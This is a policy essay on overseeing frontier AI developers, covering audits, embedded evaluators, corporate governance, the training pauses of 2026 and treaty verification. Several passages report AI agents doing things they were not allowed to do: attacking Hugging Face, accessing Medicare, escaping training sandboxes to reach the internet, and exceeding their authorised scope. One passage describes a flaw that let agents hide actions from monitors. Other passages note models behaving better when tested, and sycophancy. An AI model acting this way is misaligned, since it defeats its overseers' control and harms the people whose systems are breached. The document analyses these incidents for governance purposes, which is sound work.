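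Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators on the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started on that tier with one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, remaining employees who fear the same treatment may tell evaluators less, and auditors often learn from interviews which records to request.

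### New York's experience with compulsory audits

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool that helps them choose whom to hire or promote. They must also publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 20 percent of women and 25 percent of men, the women's ratio is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

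Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the law's early effects in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job seeker would. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Some had no such tool, while others may have seen a bad result and concluded that the law did not apply. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

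The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in two years. Job applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

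Illinois avoids part of this problem because its law uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers it covers, so a large developer has less room to argue that it is exempt. The state also needs to watch only a handful of companies. But the Comptroller found that the city's officials missed most of the potential violations even when they examined the right companies, and Illinois officials could do the same.

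### What the incidents of 2026 revealed about detection

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then investigated and published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR established how many agents had taken part, what they seemed to be trying to achieve, and that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

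This was impressive work, and an outsider with access only to the model's outputs could not have done it. It shows that outsiders can explain an incident within weeks if the developer opens its records. But the victim had already noticed the attack, so the case is weak evidence that outside investigators would have discovered it.

An incident in Australia took longer to reach the authorities. An AI system gained access to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government received a report about it on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how long it took anyone to notice the access or how long they then took to report it. Better monitoring is needed to shorten the first delay and stricter reporting duties to shorten the second.

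Annual audits would not reliably shorten either delay. If an incident is equally likely on any day of the year, the next annual audit is six months away on average. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the 72 hours begin only when they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. The definition of such an incident is also narrow. When access to a government database injured nobody, it would usually count only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

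Embedded evaluators could do better because they are present all year and can read logs as they appear. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the METR researchers to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice. The inspectors also work for a public authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish.

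### Who pays and chooses the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Illinois bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, even on a fixed fee.

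Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a field experiment that changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

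The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of payment from that of the repeated measurements. Smokestack emissions are also easier to measure twice than a developer's safety culture. The experiment is still strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects both what they report and what the audited firms do.

AI auditors could be funded in a similar way. According to the California committee, the policy framework that Anthropic published in June proposed using government money or a common fund. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that a draft bill the company later shared privately with lawmakers would have let developers pay their own evaluators. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

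A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business ties to a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

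### Too few auditors, and AI to help them

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has few such standards. California business groups called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" when they opposed AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that SB 813 does not require auditors to have a minimum amount of experience or to use independently validated methods. The criticism is fair, even though the group's members would prefer fewer audits. A state designation could make an inexperienced auditor look more reliable than it is.

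Waiting for the profession to mature probably won't solve this, because few people will train as AI auditors if nobody has to hire them. The Illinois deadline creates demand for auditors and leaves 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits. California could then use its criteria and registry to remove the worst firms. Governments could also lend their specialists, but they compete with developers for the same people.

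Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave better than in ordinary use, so auditors also need records of the models' real work and tests that closely resemble it.

AI could help a small team read those records by searching the 30,000 sessions in the earlier example within hours. Regulators facing the same volume may be unable to supervise AI without it. But a regulator that used the audited developer's model would depend on the company it supervised. The model might miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, and a regulator that ordered the model withdrawn would also halt its own work. Using a rival developer's model would help, though models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

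An auditor can measure how well the AI tool detects violations by planting fake ones. Suppose the auditor hides 100 fake violations among the sessions and the tool finds 80. If the tool also finds eight real violations, the true number is probably about ten. This estimate will be too low if real violations are harder to spot than fake ones, so people still need to read a random sample of sessions.

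### Private regulators and a FINRA for AI

Some proposals would give private bodies more responsibility than an auditor has. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private regulators and that developers choose whether to join one. A developer that meets its regulator's standard would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. Ball thinks a central government agency would adapt too slowly and competing regulators would find better methods.

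Competition could also reward the most lenient regulator. Ball's safeguards against this include government oversight, but the government would need enough expertise to tell an efficient regulator from a lax one. If certification brings legal protection, a certificate given in error could leave victims without compensation. SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of this idea, with civil immunity for certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Under the enacted law, an audit is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit and does not decide the outcome.

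Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body could pay higher salaries than a government agency and draw on the industry's knowledge. Altman praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

Ramzanali and Lenhart think the comparison leaves out what makes FINRA work. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves and supervises its work. AI has no comparable body of law or agency. They also cite critics who doubt that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

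Another difference is the number of firms. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, so if it expels one, investors can use another. Expelling one of three or four leading AI developers would disrupt many of its customers, so the developer might not believe a threat to expel it.

### When failing a system would hurt its users

An auditor with full access, independent funding and clear evidence of a fault may still hesitate to report that an AI system has failed. If the report would force hospitals to stop using the system, the auditor may worry that this would do more harm than the fault. The developer, the hospitals and the government may all press for a milder conclusion.

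A financial auditor must consider whether a company can stay in business for the next year. During the banking crisis, in the winter of 2008–09, an auditor who publicly doubted that a large British bank would survive could have made its customers withdraw their money and caused the failure the auditor feared. The biggest audit firms later told a House of Lords committee that they had discussed the problem with a Treasury minister. They approved the banks' accounts without a warning, partly because they expected the government to support the banks. Their conclusion may have been correct, since the support did come, but readers of the accounts did not learn how much the banks relied on it.

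The wording "substantially complied" gives an AI auditor similar discretion. An auditor under pressure could describe a serious fault as a deviation that the developer is already correcting. Automatic penalties might increase that pressure. If a system had to be withdrawn immediately after a failed audit, the auditor would be deciding whether hospitals lost it, and would have a strong reason to find it compliant.

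A better arrangement would have the auditor report the fault and its severity to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and leave the regulator to decide whether to order a repair, a restriction or a withdrawal. The regulator would face the same pressure, but it could consult customers and give them time to prepare, and it would have to defend its choice in public. Customers would also need to know about the fault. Illinois gives the developer 30 days to publish a redacted report, so a hospital could learn that its supplier had broken the rules without learning whether the fault affected its own patients.

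## Can a developer's own governance restrain it?

A developer can act on an auditor's report without waiting for a regulator. It also sees its own test results first and can stop a training run or a launch the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic have internal bodies and written policies meant to make them stop even when that is expensive.

| Device | Intended effect | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
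|---|---|---|---|
| Control by a non-profit (OpenAI) | Directors answer to a foundation with a public mission | The foundation's board; state attorneys general | The foundation and the company, if the attorneys general don't object |
| Public benefit corporation (both) | Directors weigh a public purpose against profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and the shareholders |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | People with no financial stake choose much of the board | The trustees | All seven co-founders together with a majority of shareholder votes |
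| Safety committee (both) | Some directors concentrate on risk | At OpenAI, the committee, under an agreement with California; at Anthropic, the board | At OpenAI, the company with California's consent; at Anthropic, the board |
| Safety framework (both) | Each danger requires certain safeguards | The developer; California can fine it for breaking its own framework | The developer |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report dangers without losing their jobs | The employee, in court | The legislature |

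### Who chooses the directors

Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

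In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that doubt against the price. But Delaware law gives such directors wide discretion, and the public cannot sue them over what they decide, so the status does more to protect a board that chooses caution than to restrain one that is reckless.

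The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove every director. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general confirms this power and lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model that has passed the company's safety thresholds. Otherwise, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model after an internal group has assessed the risks.

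Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, who studies non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who wrote about people losing the ability to take work back from AI, joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

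Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a parent foundation. The trust's five trustees hold a special share with no financial value. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but La Nación reports that it elects only three on its own. Shareholders elect another three, and the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control the committee. If the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three about a dangerous model, the seventh would decide.

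A majority of Anthropic's seven co-founders directs their block of votes, so four people could control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to persuade the directors to do it or replace enough of them. They also seem to have been slow to use the power they had. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left six directors, and under the rules at the time, Dario Amodei could break a tie.

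Removing the trust is harder than outvoting it, because all seven co-founders would have to agree and win a majority of shareholder votes. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Both have run large organisations, but neither built his career in AI safety. It is also unclear whether a release has to go before the board. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for this in the prospectus.

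### The week OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board already had full legal control of the company through the same non-profit. On the 17th it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The staff did most to reverse the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and offered to hire them. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return.

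OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not make the other employees stay. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. In principle, the board could therefore credibly threaten to shut the company down. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same models there, under a board with no such mission, so closing OpenAI would have destroyed a great deal of value while preventing little harm.

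An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how staff would react if a board halted a model that they also thought dangerous. It is still strong evidence that the right to appoint and remove people gives little control when those people can take the work elsewhere. The memorandum with California strengthens the Foundation's legal position but does not stop employees from leaving.

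### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports.

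Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This argument has some force, because customers could switch to a rival within days and the dangerous ability might appear in another developer's model a few months later. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none will pause.

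The revision closely resembles the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. In 2023, the promise was easy for Anthropic to keep because its models were far from the danger it had in mind. By 2026, keeping it might have meant giving up the company's position in the market. No outsider had to agree to the change, because Anthropic had made the promise only to itself and the public. Two days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic refused to drop its two contractual limits on military use, at a cost it puts in the billions. The company was therefore willing to lose money over a principle, even though it had given up the promise that would have made it stop building.

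California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can punish a developer for breaking a commitment that is still in force, but not for withdrawing it first.

Employees may be the first to notice when a company stops following its framework. California's law protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. The law does not protect such reports to outside evaluators, so it might not help the two OpenAI employees who believed they lost their jobs over their contact with evaluators.

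Whistleblower protection matters because developers have discouraged criticism before. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. Even with protection, a whistleblower can only supply information, and someone else has to stop the model.

### The pauses of 2026

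The best evidence for self-restraint comes from the second half of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. This pause lasted two weeks. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, with limits on its use for hacking.

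In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the restricted environments where it trains models. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access from the training environment and resumed training on 1 October.

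OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume training, although it had an interest in resuming. It said its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

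OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

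The pauses were real sacrifices, since a new model may lead its competitors for only seven weeks. A developer indifferent to safety might have fixed the faults while training continued. But the companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since another escape could have brought lawsuits and regulation. Companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a committee insisted on any of the pauses or management chose them.

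### Restraint over products that people already use

All of these decisions affected training, testing or models not yet released to the public. No hospital had built its work around GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it interrupted no existing service. In the withdrawal model, *c* was close to zero for customers, and the developer bore most of the cost. Customers could also keep using and paying for the older models.

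Withdrawing a widely used product would be a much harder test. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is about $183 million a day. If it had switched off all its products for 11 days, it would have lost about $2 billion in sales. It would still have had to pay for cloud computing, for which it owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $123 million a day.

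Anthropic could afford such an interruption, since it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The larger risk is that customers would move to a rival and stay there. Easy switching protects customers if one developer fails, but it also makes stopping voluntarily riskier for a developer.

The known cases of developers pulling back released products are smaller or only partial. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Users lost almost nothing, because OpenAI restored the previous version within days. In November 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This took a feature away from people who used the product heavily, but they were a minority of users, and the company was facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

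Users can also pressure a developer to keep a model it wants to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working. The protests led the company to restore the old model for paying customers within days, even though the replacement was arguably better technically. OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o on safety grounds, but a developer that wanted to withdraw a popular model because it was dangerous could expect more such protests.

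### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its directors' basic duty stayed the same, but more people can now sue to enforce it. Under Delaware law, shareholders who sue over that duty must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At a value of almost $2 trillion, 2 percent would be nearly $40 billion, so the minimum is now $2 million, which a campaign group could plausibly raise. Winning would still be difficult because courts defer to directors' judgement.

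Listed companies must also disclose more. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out a lot of information, and thinks this could restrain Anthropic as much as its formal structure does. But investors will mostly ask about profits, and an employee's warning about a model is unlikely to appear in a quarterly report.

Anthropic's share price gives everyone at the company a daily reason to care about growth. NPR puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. If the delay of a major model cut the share price by 5 percent, they would lose almost $12 billion, or about $2.2 million each on average. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens their personal interest, but they may still want more money to give to good causes.

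The founders' control of Anthropic has a mixed effect on safety. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. That partly helps safety, because outside investors cannot vote out directors who delay a release. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. But the founders' control also means that few people could overrule them if they became less cautious.

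Revenue growth strengthens these pressures. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. On the day of the listing, Amodei argued that money makes restraint easier. He said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. That is a stronger promise than the February policy, which makes a pause depend partly on competitors. OpenAI has also filed preliminary papers for a listing, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans.

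### Slowing down together

If no developer wants to pause alone, an agreement between them could help. Amodei proposed one on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It has three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the first. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

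thezvi reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down by itself. He also reads it as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do the work of improving AI, which is the development that many supporters of a slowdown most want to delay. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5. This was consistent with what it had promised, but it shows how little the promise restricted.

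Sceptics think these proposals would benefit the companies. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik describes the regulation big AI firms want as "tantamount to self-regulation". An agreed slowdown could also make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up, and let the leading companies spend less on training while they kept selling existing models. Anthropic had a further reason to want a slowdown in September, since it was struggling against OpenAI that quarter, according to thezvi.

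A developer's proposal for a slowdown can serve its own interests and still be right, so the better test is whether the developer would accept terms that hurt it, such as letting an outside body decide when training may resume. Anthropic and OpenAI have not offered that. Competition law is another obstacle. Regulators usually treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel, so governments would probably have to authorise a real slowdown.

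On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

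Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety committees and had promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord added little to their commitments. It might add more for the other signatories. A company that ignores it faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, depending on who is president and how he feels about the company. The government could strengthen the promises by writing them into its contracts, since all six companies want its business. Each company would then risk losing sales if it dismissed its auditor, although an agency that relied on the company's system might be reluctant to end the contract.

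## Can treaties hold when states themselves rely on the systems?

A government could order every developer in its territory to slow down, so that none lost customers to a domestic rival. But developers in other countries might carry on, so the government would face the argument Anthropic made in February. States can try to solve this with a treaty, but no authority above them can force a powerful government to keep one. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

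### How states keep promises without an enforcer

Treaties depend mainly on reciprocity, meaning each state limits itself as long as the others do. That requires verification, because a government cannot respond to cheating it has not noticed. A state may also stay in a treaty because other countries could cut trade with it or refuse later agreements if it left.

Treaties that limit AI systems are harder to sustain when states depend on those systems. A state that limits a system its army or economy relies on is worse off immediately, and benefits only if others comply. Verification becomes more intrusive, because inspectors may need to look inside military networks, banks and hospitals. Leaving the treaty becomes more attractive, because the state regains full use of the system, and countries that rent its AI may be afraid to punish it.

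Suppose states A and B each use a risky AI system in their armed forces. A state that limits its system loses 3 units of military and economic value a month. Each state gains 5 units a month when the other limits its system, because it faces less danger.

| Invented monthly payoffs | B limits its system | B keeps using it |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its system | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
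| A keeps using it | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does this month, A gets 3 units more by keeping its system. B is in the same position, so both keep their systems and get nothing, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

Restraint can survive if the two states expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose the agreement matters for 24 months, and either state will abandon it for good on catching the other cheating. Complying throughout earns 48 units. Cheating earns 5 units for each month it stays hidden and nothing afterwards, so it pays only if it stays hidden for more than 9.6 months. More generally, restraint survives if

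detection time < *L* × (*b* − *d*) / *b*

where *L* is the number of months the agreement matters, *b* is the monthly benefit of the other side's restraint, and *d* is the monthly cost of one's own.

If both states come to rely on their systems more, so that *d* rises from 3 to 4, inspectors have to catch a cheat within 4.8 months. If *d* reaches 5, neither side gains anything from mutual restraint, and no amount of inspection can make a treaty hold. A good fallback that cut *d* to 2 would extend the limit to 14.4 months. Preparing hospitals and armies to work without a system therefore makes a treaty easier to keep too.

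Racing makes agreement harder because a government that expects a decisive lead within six months may care little about what happens afterwards. If *L* is 6 and *d* is 3, inspectors would have to detect cheating within 2.4 months. But an unreliable system can endanger the army that uses it. If that danger outweighed the system's value, *d* would be negative and each state would limit its own system without a treaty.

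### The Framework Convention and what it leaves out

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, but it was still not in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May.

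The Convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen member states have signed, and San Marino's ratification would count as much as Britain's.

Signatories already have to avoid acts that would defeat the Convention's purpose, but they can enjoy the good publicity without changing their laws. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio relays, calls the Convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mostly as a signal. Once it is in force, a conference of its members will interpret it and monitor how they apply it, but the conference will not be a court and will be unable to impose sanctions.

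The Convention also lets states exempt the systems they may need most. It does not cover national defence, and its members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, as the European Commission (2025) noted when it proposed that the EU join. In SecurityWeek, the legal expert Francesca Fanucci calls the Convention's principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubts anyone could enforce them. The Convention is a little stricter about testing. It generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, but covers tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

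The Convention may change little for companies in Europe. Its members can choose how to deal with private developers, and the EU has declared that it will use the AI Act, which already applies to those developers. Because the Act also excludes purely military uses, the Commission could order a model removed from a hospital while an army kept using it. National parliaments can still restrict their own armed forces, but the EU would not require this.

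The United Nations has also kept military AI separate. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. The panel can assess evidence and the Dialogue can bring governments together, but neither can order a state to do anything. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade, but they work by consensus, so a single state that relies on such weapons can block a ban.

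### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also described the channel as a way for each country to alert the other to serious incidents.

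The November exchange produced two announcements but no published rules. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the 19th. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Neither government appears to have published any testing methods they may have exchanged. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

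Bessent's account is the main evidence for the military understanding. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. In its own account, China says AI should stay under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to approve each strike.

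If an AI system proposed 3,000 targets during a ten-hour shift, an officer who had to approve each one would have 12 seconds per target and might do little more than press a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The army would then depend on the system's judgement even though a human was involved in every decision.

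In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want a machine to launch its missiles, so the promise required them to give up little. An alert channel also requires little sacrifice. In the invented example, both would have a *d* close to zero, which may be why the two governments could agree on them first. These agreements can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but they are weak evidence that either government would give up an AI system it values.

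In September Trump said the United States would not put the brakes on AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also said that "we have to be careful" (both quoted by VOA). Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, giving up the lead would be a large part of *d*.

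Some people in the AI industry have pushed in the other direction. In July 2026, AI company employees addressed the pace of development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against handing society over to AI. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari reposted it and called for a pause in advanced AI development. These appeals may make a treaty more popular in the United States, but they give an American president no assurance about what Chinese laboratories are doing.

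### What inspectors could check

Each state could start by declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and any training run above an agreed size. Inspectors would then check the declaration against the evidence.

| What a state would declare | What others could measure | What it could hide | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Buildings, cooling and power use, by satellite and site visits | Small sites, or AI chips inside an ordinary data centre | Usable now |
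| Chips and their locations | Sales records, serial numbers and signal delays | Smuggled chips, or chips made at home | Counting is possible; location checks are new |
| Large training runs | Copies of the model that chips save during training | Training on undeclared chips | Research designs |
| Models in use | Signed records of which program a chip is running | Copies on small servers | Parts exist, but not for use against a hostile state |
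| Human approval of military decisions | Logs and observed exercises | Whether the officer really used any judgement | No agreed method |

Signal delays can show roughly where a chip is because data cannot travel through optical fibre faster than about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a trusted computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A fast reply can therefore confirm that a chip is near its declared location, but a slow reply does not show where the chip is, because a cheat can add delay.

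In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious scheme for verifying training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that it produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales, since the scheme fails if a state has enough chips the inspectors don't know about.

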